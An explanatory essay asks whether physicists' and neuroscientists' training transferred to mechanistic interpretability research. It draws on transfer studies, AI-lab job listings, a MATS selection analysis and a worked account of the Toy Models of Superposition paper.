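# Physicists and Neuroscientists in AI Interpretability Research: What Expertise Carried Over

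## What interpretability researchers do, and what would show that expertise transferred

Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The field is young, and many of its researchers first trained in other fields, often physics, neuroscience or mathematics. It is hard to establish whether that training made them better at interpretability, because a physicist who does well in it might have done just as well after a degree in computer science.

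### What a transformer computes

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that this starting list encodes the token and its position in the text. The list is the initial state of the token's residual stream, which every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

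The streams then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token's list by itself. Neither block overwrites the list. Each one computes a correction and adds it, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes in essence as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

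Here *x* is the residual stream as it enters the layer. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. At any depth, the residual stream is the starting list plus everything the blocks so far have added. This makes the model easier to understand, because a researcher can split the sum into its parts and see what each block contributed.

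Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. No engineer decides what they will mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, which is why researchers have to discover it. Researchers most want to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, for example that a passage is about Texas or that the writer is hedging.

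Researchers can sometimes find a feature in a single neuron, which is one number inside a block. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recalls that researchers found a "car detector" neuron in an image model and showed that it drew on wheel detectors for the area below the car. But when his company, Anthropic, studied language models, most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers therefore tend to look for a feature as a direction, a fixed weighted sum of many activations. The larger the sum on a given input, the more strongly the feature is present.

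### One result, and how to test it

According to Amodei, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers call such a group of interacting features a circuit. The middle step is the interesting part of the claim, because a model that had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer.

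A researcher has to intervene on the model to tell the two apart. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, then suppressing the "Texas" feature should spoil the answer, and replacing it with a "California" feature should push the model towards Sacramento. If the model has memorised the link, neither change would affect the answer. Barez and colleagues' definition of the field requires a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A correlation between an activation and a property of the text only suggests what to test.

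An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's output without showing how the model normally uses that feature. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Barez and colleagues treat "this intervention changes the behaviour" as a much weaker claim than "this is the mechanism".

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the whole process as taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. When the test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the researcher cut the network into the wrong parts. No procedure can determine which, so a researcher's experience ought to help in judging it.

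### What a newcomer can bring

Technical tools are the simplest kind of expertise to transfer. Features are directions and layers are sums, so a person fluent in linear algebra can start work almost at once. But machine learning graduates also know linear algebra, so its usefulness isn't evidence that a physics degree helped. A tool counts as transferred expertise when people already in the field lacked it or didn't think to use it, and the newcomer used it to find something they had missed.

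Knowledge of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, may be an example of expertise that transferred. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) by a Fourier method, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone with years of experience in Fourier analysis was presumably more likely to recognise it. That would also be true of any electrical engineer, so before crediting physics we would want to know who else studied such networks and what they concluded.

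A method can also spread to a new field without the people who developed it. Barez and colleagues trace the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, to decades of research on sparse coding. Amodei calls it an existing technique from signal processing. Whichever account is right, researchers from any field can read the earlier papers, so a method's origin doesn't show that people from that field were better at using it.

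Research habits are harder to trace to a source. Physicists are used to building toy models, which are systems simplified to isolate one effect and small enough to analyse fully. They are also used to phenomenology, which means measuring regularities and fitting laws to them before anyone knows the mechanism. Experimental neuroscientists learn to ask what else could have produced an effect, and to run the control that would rule it out. To show transfer, newcomers from either field would have to use these habits in their studies more than comparable colleagues without the background, and their studies would have to hold up better when other people repeated them.

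Researchers also import whole theories, which can mislead them most easily because a rich theory's vocabulary can describe almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues link the early focus on single neurons to the "neuron doctrine", the view in neuroscience that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Neurons in both artificial and biological networks later turned out to respond to several kinds of feature at once, so to that extent the borrowed theory led researchers to focus on the wrong unit.

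The dynamical-systems approach, a more recent import from neuroscience, treats the state of a brain as a point moving along a path. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) applies it to the residual stream and reports, among other results, that individual units stay strongly correlated from one layer to the next. Some of that correlation would be expected without any neuroscience, because each layer adds its output to the existing value. To count as having carried over, a theory should predict the result of a measurement that people without the theory would have predicted wrongly or wouldn't have thought to make.

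In each case, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the comparison group. Ideally, one would assign students at random to physics or computer science, send them all into interpretability, and have judges who don't know their backgrounds assess the results. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so the practical substitute is to find people without the background who worked on the same problem at about the same time, with similar mentors and computing power. One should also count the newcomers whose imported ideas failed, though they are hard to find because failed ideas often go unpublished.

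### What psychologists have found about transfer

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, define near transfer as a skill generalising between closely related domains, such as driving one car and driving another, and far transfer as a skill generalising between loosely related ones, such as Latin and mathematics. They pooled experiments that gave children music lessons, chess lessons or working-memory training and then tested other abilities. Music lessons seemed to raise scores by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when that group took up another new activity. For working-memory training the figures were 0.18 and 0.05, although the training improved performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, describe the same limit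 on far transfer for cognitive-training programmes generally.

A child who has taken a term of music lessons is a poor model for a physicist with a doctorate who moves into a field that uses much of the same mathematics. A more useful finding is that chess players outscore other people on cognitive tests by about half a standard deviation. Sala and Gobet think the most likely reason is that more able people take up chess and excel at it. More able people may likewise be more likely to pursue and complete physics doctorates.

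In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) asked 4 memory researchers, 6 psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates to investigate why people remember things better when they space out their study sessions. Participants had two candidate theories and a simulated laboratory with six variables to adjust. All ten psychologists referred to the theories from their first experiment onwards. Among the undergraduates, 64 per cent of those with higher mathematics scores and 6 per cent of the rest referred to the theories at any point. Over a third of the undergraduates based at least one conclusion on opinion alone, while none of the psychologists did.

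So the general habits of experiment carried over from one area of psychology to another, but knowledge of the subject did not. The memory researchers varied the type of memory test more often than the other psychologists, because they knew that results in their field often depend on it. All four worked out that one of the theories was false, which far fewer of the other participants did. Schunn and Anderson describe a similar split in Schraagen's earlier *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, which asked people to design a taste test for cola. Psychologists from outside sensory research planned as systematically as the specialists, but they often produced logical designs that were unlikely to work in practice.

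These were all psychologists, so the transfer was fairly near. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, tested transfer between more distant fields by giving 11 biology and 17 psychology graduate students one simulated task from each field. The graduate students changed fewer variables at a time than 33 undergraduates did (1.23 against 1.42 per experiment, where one is ideal), explored more of the range and interpreted the data better. They did about as well in the other field as in their own, with no detectable difference, though a study with groups this small could have missed a moderate one. The graduate students also failed to follow up the anomalies that Harrison and Schunn had planted in the data, in either field.

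This suggests that research habits could transfer to interpretability, but that skills that depend on knowing the subject are less likely to. The study also leaves out a large part of research, because participants were given a question, a list of variables and a working laboratory, and didn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking.

Studies of real careers do include that decision, but their measurements are cruder. The study reviewed in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) found that scientists' research has less impact the further they move from their earlier focus. The unnamed evaluator praised the data but thought the study had under-explored the benefits of moving and had not ruled out other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. Impact also measures how much attention research gets, so a newcomer's work can be correct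 and still score low because few people read it.

### Four signs of independent judgment

If AI systems do more of the research, choosing problems and assessing claims soundly without relying on a mentor may become a larger share of the human work. Barez and colleagues still consider human judgment essential, but they describe tools that extract millions of features without supervision, propose candidate circuits, write explanations in plain language and make a first check of hypotheses. It is unclear how quickly someone from outside the field can learn to choose problems and assess claims well.

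Judgment can't be observed directly, so one has to infer it from what researchers do. An early sign is that a newcomer chooses their own problem. However, papers seldom record who had the idea, and a fellow who picks from a supervisor's list has chosen only in a limited sense. People with poor judgment also choose their own problems, so the choice is weak evidence until the results are known.

Finding an error in a result that others had accepted is better evidence, because third parties can check it. It shows that the researcher can judge a claim independently of prevailing opinion, but not that they can pick a fruitful problem. Finding errors also depends on how many there are to find. Barez and colleagues say that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the output seems intuitively plausible, so a careful newcomer may find mistakes sooner than they would in a mature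 science, even if their judgment is no better.

Some researchers give up a method they built or championed because the evidence went against it. This sign of transferred expertise is hard to fake because they have something to lose by doing it. But people also drop methods when funding moves or an employer changes direction, and outsiders can have trouble telling these reasons apart. A published test showing that the method failed helps, ideally one that the researcher designed before knowing the outcome. Researchers whose first method happened to be sound have no chance to show this sign.

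The remaining sign is that other people trust the newcomer's judgment enough to have them supervise, review papers or decide whom a team hires. This trust draws on the opinion of colleagues who have seen the person reason at length, which no publication record captures. However, it can come before or after the skill itself. A growing field short of mentors will promote people early, and seniority earned elsewhere counts for a lot. An editor may well ask an eminent neuroscientist to review interpretability papers before she has written one.

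## Who moved into interpretability, and why they were hired

In 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team advertised for new colleagues in a Twitter thread. The team wrote that most of its members had come from earlier careers in physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. According to the same exchange, three of Anthropic's seven founders had doctorates in physics.

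It's hard to get a headcount from this. "Most" could mean six people in ten or nine in ten, and a software engineer who takes up machine learning research makes a much smaller career change than a biologist does. The founders' doctorates show the backgrounds of the people who set up the company, not of those who do its interpretability research. The team was also using the thread to recruit and urged people without experience in the area to apply, so it had a reason to emphasize how many outsiders it already had.

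### How large the movement is

The 2023 figures are also old for this industry. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and around 3,000 by May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart published by the news site The Information. A team that recruited during that growth may now have quite a different mix of backgrounds. On the team's current web page, Anthropic describes what the team studies but not its size or its members' backgrounds.

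Other employers give little more information about their researchers' fields. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, describes its staff mainly by their previous employers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Palantir) or the university they are on leave from, which doesn't show what they studied. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, that a lot of people in interpretability come from cognitive science or computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study nervous systems. He gave no number and didn't include physics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published a breakdown of staff by field.

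*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, with technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year. It lists interpretability among the three largest categories of that work. Safety organisations therefore probably employ a few hundred interpretability researchers at most, and only some of those had a first career in another science. The estimate may miss university groups that study neural networks for reasons unrelated to safety.

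### The authors of one large paper

Because figures are missing, one option is to look up what each person in a fixed group of researchers studied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in a machine learning journal in September 2025, provides a convenient group because it has 29 authors from universities, companies and non-profits.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (Sharkey et al.) lists affiliations but not degrees for its 29 authors. Six were at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, three each at Anthropic and MIT, and two each at Google DeepMind and Northeastern University. The other 13 each had a different affiliation.

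Degrees take longer to count, because each one needs a supporting biographical statement. A host at Stanford introduced Joshua Batson, at his lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, as a pure mathematician by training who later worked in genomics and microscopy. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda as a Cambridge graduate without naming his subject. That gives one mathematician and 28 people whose subject is unknown, including 27 authors whose training nobody has yet traced for this purpose, which is too little information to calculate a percentage.

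Job titles are a poor basis for guessing the rest, since even a full biography can be hard to classify. Trenton Bricken, who has published interpretability research at Anthropic, earned a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard. According to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*, he designed his own undergraduate degree on biological and artificial intelligence. He could reasonably count as a biologist, a neuroscientist, or someone who had been heading for AI all along.

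A complete count of the 29 wouldn't represent the field either. A fifth of them worked at one organisation, which also supplied the paper's two corresponding authors. None listed OpenAI as an affiliation, although OpenAI has an interpretability team. A paper that sets out a field's open problems also tends to attract established researchers, so the count would under-represent newcomers and leave out everyone who tried interpretability and gave up. With 29 people, reclassifying one author changes a percentage by more than three points.

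### Why they left their old fields

The most obvious attraction for a neuroscientist is access to the system being studied. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern and is one of the 29, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that it can take five years to look at a handful of neurons in mice. In an artificial network, a researcher can look at billions of signals within minutes. Ho makes the same point, describing "perfect access" to the neurons, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the attention patterns.

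Experiments on a network are also easier to control. A researcher can freeze the network, reset it to exactly the same state and run the trial again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a mouse. Bau adds that the difficulty then becomes sifting through so much data. This suggests that neuroscientists no longer need their training in getting clean recordings from living tissue, because every recording from a network is already clean. Knowing which of a billion signals to look at and what to conclude from them might still be useful.

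Theoretical physicists may be troubled more by a lack of experiments than by the difficulty of doing them. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) explains the move from a postdoc at Berkeley to Anthropic in October 2024. Yao writes that theoretical physics had been short of experiments for many years, which made it hard to judge objectively whether a piece of theory mattered or to settle disagreements. Quantum computing was the other option, but hardware seemed to be the bottleneck. Yao compares AI research to the study of heat in the seventeenth century, when Boyle could establish how a gas's pressure varies with its volume before anyone knew what heat was.

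Physicists are used to that phenomenology, so it's easy to see why someone with Yao's training would feel at home. But Yao writes about improving models and doesn't mention interpretability, so the essay is evidence about why physicists join AI companies in general.

Pay was another incentive to move. Anthropic has advertised salaries of $315,000 to $560,000 for interpretability researchers, and OpenAI $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. Goodfire advertised a research scientist position at $200,000 to $400,000 plus equity. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study of why universities struggle to keep AI researchers, reports that since 2001, earnings for the top 1 per cent of those in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Those who left universities for industry were mostly young. The study covers people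 who were already AI researchers, and a physicist or neuroscientist deciding whether to leave a postdoctoral post probably faced an even wider gap.

Cuts to American research funding have given neuroscientists another reason to move to industry. In *Now hiring*, a report for the news site Semafor, Jones (2025) cites an estimate that the National Institutes of Health had cut $323 million in neuroscience grants by June 2025. *How will the field's relationship to industry change over the next decade?* (The Transmitter, 2025) reports that most survey respondents expected neuroscience's ties with industry to grow, and suggests that the upheaval in funding might speed this up.

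However, the cuts came about two years after Anthropic described a team made up mostly of people from other fields, so they can't explain how that team formed. They may explain some later moves, though the connection to interpretability is weak. Jones names interpretability and energy efficiency as the two areas of AI research closest to neuroscience. But the report's main subject, Aldo Battista, left New York University for Meta to work on the networks that recommend content on social media.

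Some people move because they think the work is urgent. Amodei wants researchers to succeed at interpretability before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, made a similar appeal to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote by video link to Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account by a neuroscientist who was there, he told the audience that they had two to three years to influence the effects of AI. He also argued that if researchers can't understand language models, which are easier to study than brains, they probably can't understand brains either.

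The audience was not very receptive and applauded an openly hostile question. The neuroscientist agreed with Olah's technical arguments but thought he had misjudged the audience. In the past, people could go into neuroscience because they were interested in intelligent systems or in the brain, without having to say which. Now that artificial systems are so capable, the people interested in intelligent systems have mostly left for AI, while those interested in the brain have mostly stayed. This is one person's impression, but if it's roughly right, the neuroscientists in interpretability are mostly people who were drawn to intelligent systems, and they may have been good at thinking about artificial networks before they ever recorded from a neuron.

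### What employers asked for

In its 2023 thread, the Anthropic team wanted deep experience in science or engineering and some real engagement with interpretability, such as replicating a published result. The company's criteria have changed little since. In its job listing *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company asks for a strong record of scientific research "in any field" and some interpretability work. The formal minimum is a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience.

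Anthropic's rationale in the listing is that AI research is an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. It likens its interpretability work to biology or neuroscience done with purpose-built microscopes. It asks for applicants who are comfortable with messy experiments and willing to write up null results. A good laboratory scientist from almost any discipline could claim these habits, so the job is open to physicists, but Anthropic doesn't say that it prefers them.

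OpenAI set narrower requirements for a similar job, *Researcher, Interpretability*. It looks for a doctorate or research experience in computer science, machine learning or a related field, plus at least two years of research engineering. A physicist could qualify under "related field", or through the company's allowance for experience in "spiritually related disciplines", but would have to make the case. Anthropic's requirements for its fellowship for people moving into AI safety research fall somewhere between the two. It asks for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field, and says that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows received a full-time offer.

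Two leading companies hiring for nearly the same work disagreed about how much a candidate's field of training should count. If a background in natural science gave a large and visible advantage, OpenAI would probably have noticed and changed the wording of its job listings. But listings are often boilerplate, and hiring managers don't always follow them.

In both statements, Anthropic requires candidates to have done some interpretability already. A physicist who has replicated a result in the field has shown that they can do the work, so the employer no longer needs to rely on their physics degree as evidence. The people hired this way had begun to transfer their skills before anyone paid them to, so their later success is weak evidence of how the average physicist would do.

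Employers may also hire from other fields because they have run out of the people they used to hire. Matthew Law, who works on training at OpenAI, told Jones that AI companies were turning from computer science graduates to researchers more broadly, and that the supply of AI developers was running out. A company in that position would hire more physicists and neuroscientists even if it thought they were no better than computer scientists. Law was talking about AI hiring in general, though, and interpretability teams are small, so they may never have faced the shortage.

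### Whom mentors chose for one fellowship

Better data comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with research mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) analysed how the selection worked in an unsigned report dated 10 May.

Language models scored each application. In the empirical track, which includes most interpretability projects, MATS combined the scores as

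$$\text{composite} = 0.50\,(r \times \text{research}) + 0.35\,(0.50\,\text{ML} + 0.30\,\text{software} + 0.20\,\text{maths}) + 0.15\,\text{soft skills}$$

Here ML stands for machine-learning engineering, and *r* is a multiplier that discounts research experience by its relevance to the projects the applicant applied for. It is 1.0 for directly relevant research, 0.85 for adjacent research and 0.60 for distant research. Whether a physicist's research counts as adjacent or distant therefore depends on the project. An applicant with distant research needs a raw research score two-thirds higher than an applicant with directly relevant research to receive the same credit.

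MATS set these weights by judgment. Its later check, *Are the composite weights right?*, tried other values for the adjacent and distant discounts and found none that predicted mentors' choices noticeably better, so it concluded that the current ones were close to optimal. That conclusion is a bit strong, because if a wide range of discounts predict about equally well, the data don't show which of them is right.

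About 600 people passed this stage and applied to particular mentors, who each drew up a ranked list of those they wanted. MATS then fitted a logistic regression for each research area, which estimates how each score relates to the chance of appearing on at least one mentor's list while holding the other scores fixed. The coefficients from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* are standardised, so each gives the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher:

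| Mentors' research area | Applicants in regression | Research (after discount) | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 325 | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 335 | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | 325 | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

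For interpretability mentors, mathematics had the largest coefficient, at 1.16. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplies an applicant's odds of making a list by about 3.2, which would raise a 7 per cent chance, roughly the average, to about 19 per cent. The same improvement in machine-learning engineering would raise it only to about 9 per cent. Mentors in the other two areas gave mathematics little or no weight.

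This is some of the best available evidence that interpretability researchers value mathematical ability, which physicists and mathematicians tend to have. But the score is a language model's judgment of that ability from an application, and a computer scientist strong in mathematics would benefit just as much.

The estimates are also rough, because the regression fits five coefficients to few successes. Only 41 of the 604 people who applied to interpretability mentors made a list, and the regression covers only the 325 applicants with complete scores. The earlier filter could also have exaggerated the contrast. The composite gives machine-learning engineering two and a half times the weight of mathematics, so those who passed may have differed less in engineering than the original applicants did, which would shrink the engineering coefficient. The data exclude Nanda's applicants because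 he runs his own selection.

One of the report's written takeaways is that control and oversight mentors weight mathematics strongly negatively, but the coefficient in its table is slightly positive. The report names no author to ask, so its tables are safer to rely on than its text, although this error makes others more likely.

The filter may also have removed some of the applicants these mentors would have most wanted. Mathematics makes up only 7 per cent of the composite, so the filter could have rejected a mathematician with little engineering experience and a doctorate in a field classed as distant before any interpretability mentor saw the application.

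All of this concerns whom mentors select, and mentors could be wrong about who will do good research. In earlier cohorts, for example, MATS found that applicants' coding test results predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Mathematically minded interpretability mentors might also prefer people like themselves.

### Researchers from neither physics nor neuroscience

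Olah's own career has been in machine learning. NeuronFeed's short profile, *Chris Olah*, describes him working at Google Brain, then leading interpretability research at OpenAI, then co-founding Anthropic. It mentions no earlier career in physics, neuroscience or mathematics. Ho credits Olah, Nick Cammarata and a few others at OpenAI with starting mechanistic interpretability as its researchers now think of it. If these accounts are right, a person could help found the field without first working as a professional scientist in another.

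People remember Olah, or a successful physicist, because the person did well, so neither example shows whether scientific training helps. The composition of a team has the same weakness as evidence. Suppose that 1,000 people, 300 of them physicists, apply to a laboratory that hires one in fifty regardless of field. It hires 20 people, 6 of them physicists. A visitor might notice how many physicists work there and conclude that physics is good preparation, even though physicists make up 30% of both the applicants and the hires.

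Selection bias can also come from ability. Physicists, like chess players, may have been more able before they trained, and a laboratory that hires for ability would employ many of them regardless of what they had learned in physics. The same doubt applies to any single career, such as Dan Mossing's. He is an interpretability researcher at Anthropic who says in MATS's *Dan Mossing* that he used to be a neuroscientist.

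After people enter the field, survivorship bias affects who gets counted. A neuroscientist who spent a year trying to apply a favourite theory to language models, got nowhere and returned to the laboratory doesn't appear on a company's team page, in a recruiting thread or in the author list of a paper on open problems. If a third of physicists and a tenth of computer scientists dropped out this way, a list of the people still working in the field would not show the difference.

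Correcting for both would require knowing the fields of everyone who tried to get in, including those who failed. MATS may be best placed to supply part of this information. It asks applicants about their backgrounds and knows which 41 of the 604 interpretability applicants made a mentor's list, so it could compare the success rates of physicists, neuroscientists and mathematicians with those of computer scientists who had similar scores.

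## An astrophysicist and the toy models of superposition

Adam Jermyn studied stars until 2022, and by November of that year he had co-written a paper on how neural networks store features. Several people with other backgrounds were working on the same problem at the same time, and the main paper on it records who had which idea. His career change is therefore a better test than most of whether expertise carries over between fields.

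### From stars to neural networks

On his website, Jermyn lists a physics degree from Caltech (2015), a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge (2018), a postdoctoral year at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, and a fellowship at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Astrophysics from 2019 to 2022. At Flatiron, he worked on computational tools for modelling how stars evolve and on convection and turbulence inside them, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. He then worked independently on AI safety and interpretability, and had joined Anthropic by mid-2023. He says he moved into AI because he expects advanced AI to transform the world soon and wants that to go well.

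The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* describes how, in biophysics, materials science, astrophysics and machine learning, Jermyn has looked for scaling relations (rules for how one quantity grows with another) and for the interactions that make simple systems behave in complex ways. This sounds like ideal preparation for building toy models, though a profile written after a career change tends to make the earlier career look like preparation. Jermyn won an American Physical Society award in 2015 and the International Astronomical Union's PhD prize in his division in 2018. He was an exceptional researcher before he changed fields, so it is hard to separate the effect of his training from that of his ability.

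### How the toy model works

He took up the problem of superposition. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than dimensions could still represent each feature as its own direction, with a little interference between features. But nobody could check this directly in a language model, because nobody had an independent list of the features it represents.

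Elhage, Hume and colleagues got round this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by inventing the features. Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually absent, and its number is then zero. With probability *p* it is active, and its number is picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A small *p* makes the features sparse, as they presumably are in language, where most topics are absent from most sentences.

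The network first compresses the *n* numbers into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that the network assigns to feature *i*. Multiplying *h* by the transposed matrix reads each feature back along its own direction. The bias *b* shifts each output up or down by a fixed amount, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

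$$L = \sum_{x}\sum_{i} I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance *I* sets how much an error on each feature adds to the loss. It crudely approximates how, in a real model, some features matter more than others for predicting the next token.

For comparison, the team trained the network without the ReLU. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, this linear version always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions. The two versions differ only in the ReLU, so the ReLU must be what makes superposition worthwhile.

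### The smallest case

An example with two features and one dimension shows why. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*. The network can store them in opposite directions, with *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. The compressed number is then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, then *h* is 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is active, *h* is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is right again. The network makes errors only when both are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The squared errors therefore add up to twice the square of the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages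 1/6, so the expected loss is 1/3 when both features are active. That happens with probability *p*², and the overall cost is

$$\text{opposite directions:}\quad \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.6 when only the first feature is active. The same arrangement would then have a loss of 2*p*/3, which is worse than dropping one feature.

The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other, which is *p*/2. The cost is then the variance of the feature that the network has dropped:

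$$\text{one feature stored:}\quad \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

At *p* = 0.1, storing both features in opposite directions gives a loss of 0.003, about nine times lower than the 0.031 from storing only one. At *p* = 0.9, superposition's loss is 0.27, nearly three times the 0.098 from storing one feature. The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7. A trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its directions, so it may switch between the two strategies at a different point.

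### Sharp transitions

The switch at 4/7 is the simplest example of what Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. The two arrangements are equally good there, so the lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, but the rate at which it rises with *p* drops abruptly from about 0.38 to about 0.05 as a different arrangement becomes best. A physicist would call this a first-order transition, by analogy with melting ice. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, whereas physicists usually reserve it for systems that are effectively infinite.

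To map the transitions, the researchers kept two features and one dimension and varied how often the features were active and how important the second feature was, from a tenth of the first's importance to ten times as much. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They coloured the map according to whether the network ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. The map had three regions with fairly sharp borders. Calculating the exact losses for the three arrangements produced a similar map without any training.

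Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind, repeated the experiment and solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases. He found an arrangement that the team had missed. When both features are important and often active, the network may represent them in nearly the same direction, with both weights near 1/√2, so that each output is the average of the two features. The loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as for storing one feature and outputting the other's mean, so the switch stays at 4/7. McGrath also found that some of the changes between arrangements are gradual, which explained a blurry patch on the map where the three regions meet.

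### Pentagons and tetrahedra

With more features the arrangements become stranger. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured how many dimensions each stored feature took up on average. One might expect this number to fall smoothly as the features became sparser and the network packed in more of them. Instead it stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over wide ranges. To see what was happening, the team worked out what share of a dimension each feature had to itself:

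$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the bottom measures how much all the features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature scores 1 if no others overlap with it, and two features pointing in opposite directions each score 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. The scores clustered at fractions that each matched a regular shape: 3/4 for four features at the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted).

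Splitting the loss according to how many features are active in each input helps explain the shapes. When features are very sparse, the inputs with a single active feature matter most. Under some simplifying assumptions, minimising their part of the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. This is close to the Thomson problem of finding how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere, and several of the shapes are known solutions to it.

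The regular shapes depend on the features being identical and independent. When the team made one of five features rarer, the pentagon first bent and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles to each other where there was room. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that at least some of it was specific to the toy model.

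### Whose ideas they were

This looks like the work of physicists. The team stripped a system down to one effect, drew a phase diagram with two variables, and borrowed a problem about charges on a sphere. They also compared the flat stretches in the average to the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which a material's electrical conductance sticks at certain fractions. The paper ought to be the best example of physics carrying over to interpretability, if there is one.

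The record of contributions makes the case less clear. Chris Olah suggested the toy model, ran the phase-change experiments with help from Nelson Elhage, and defined the share of a dimension. Olah's career has been in machine learning, as far as his published profile shows. Elhage ran the first experiments and noticed the flat stretches, and he and Nicholas Schiefer worked out the shapes. The paper doesn't list degrees, so counting the physicists among its sixteen authors requires other sources. Jared Kaplan, a former Johns Hopkins professor, is one of Anthropic's founders with a doctorate in physics. He proposed grouping the loss by the number of active features, which led to the comparison with the Thomson problem, but he isn't one of the five authors listed as core contributors.

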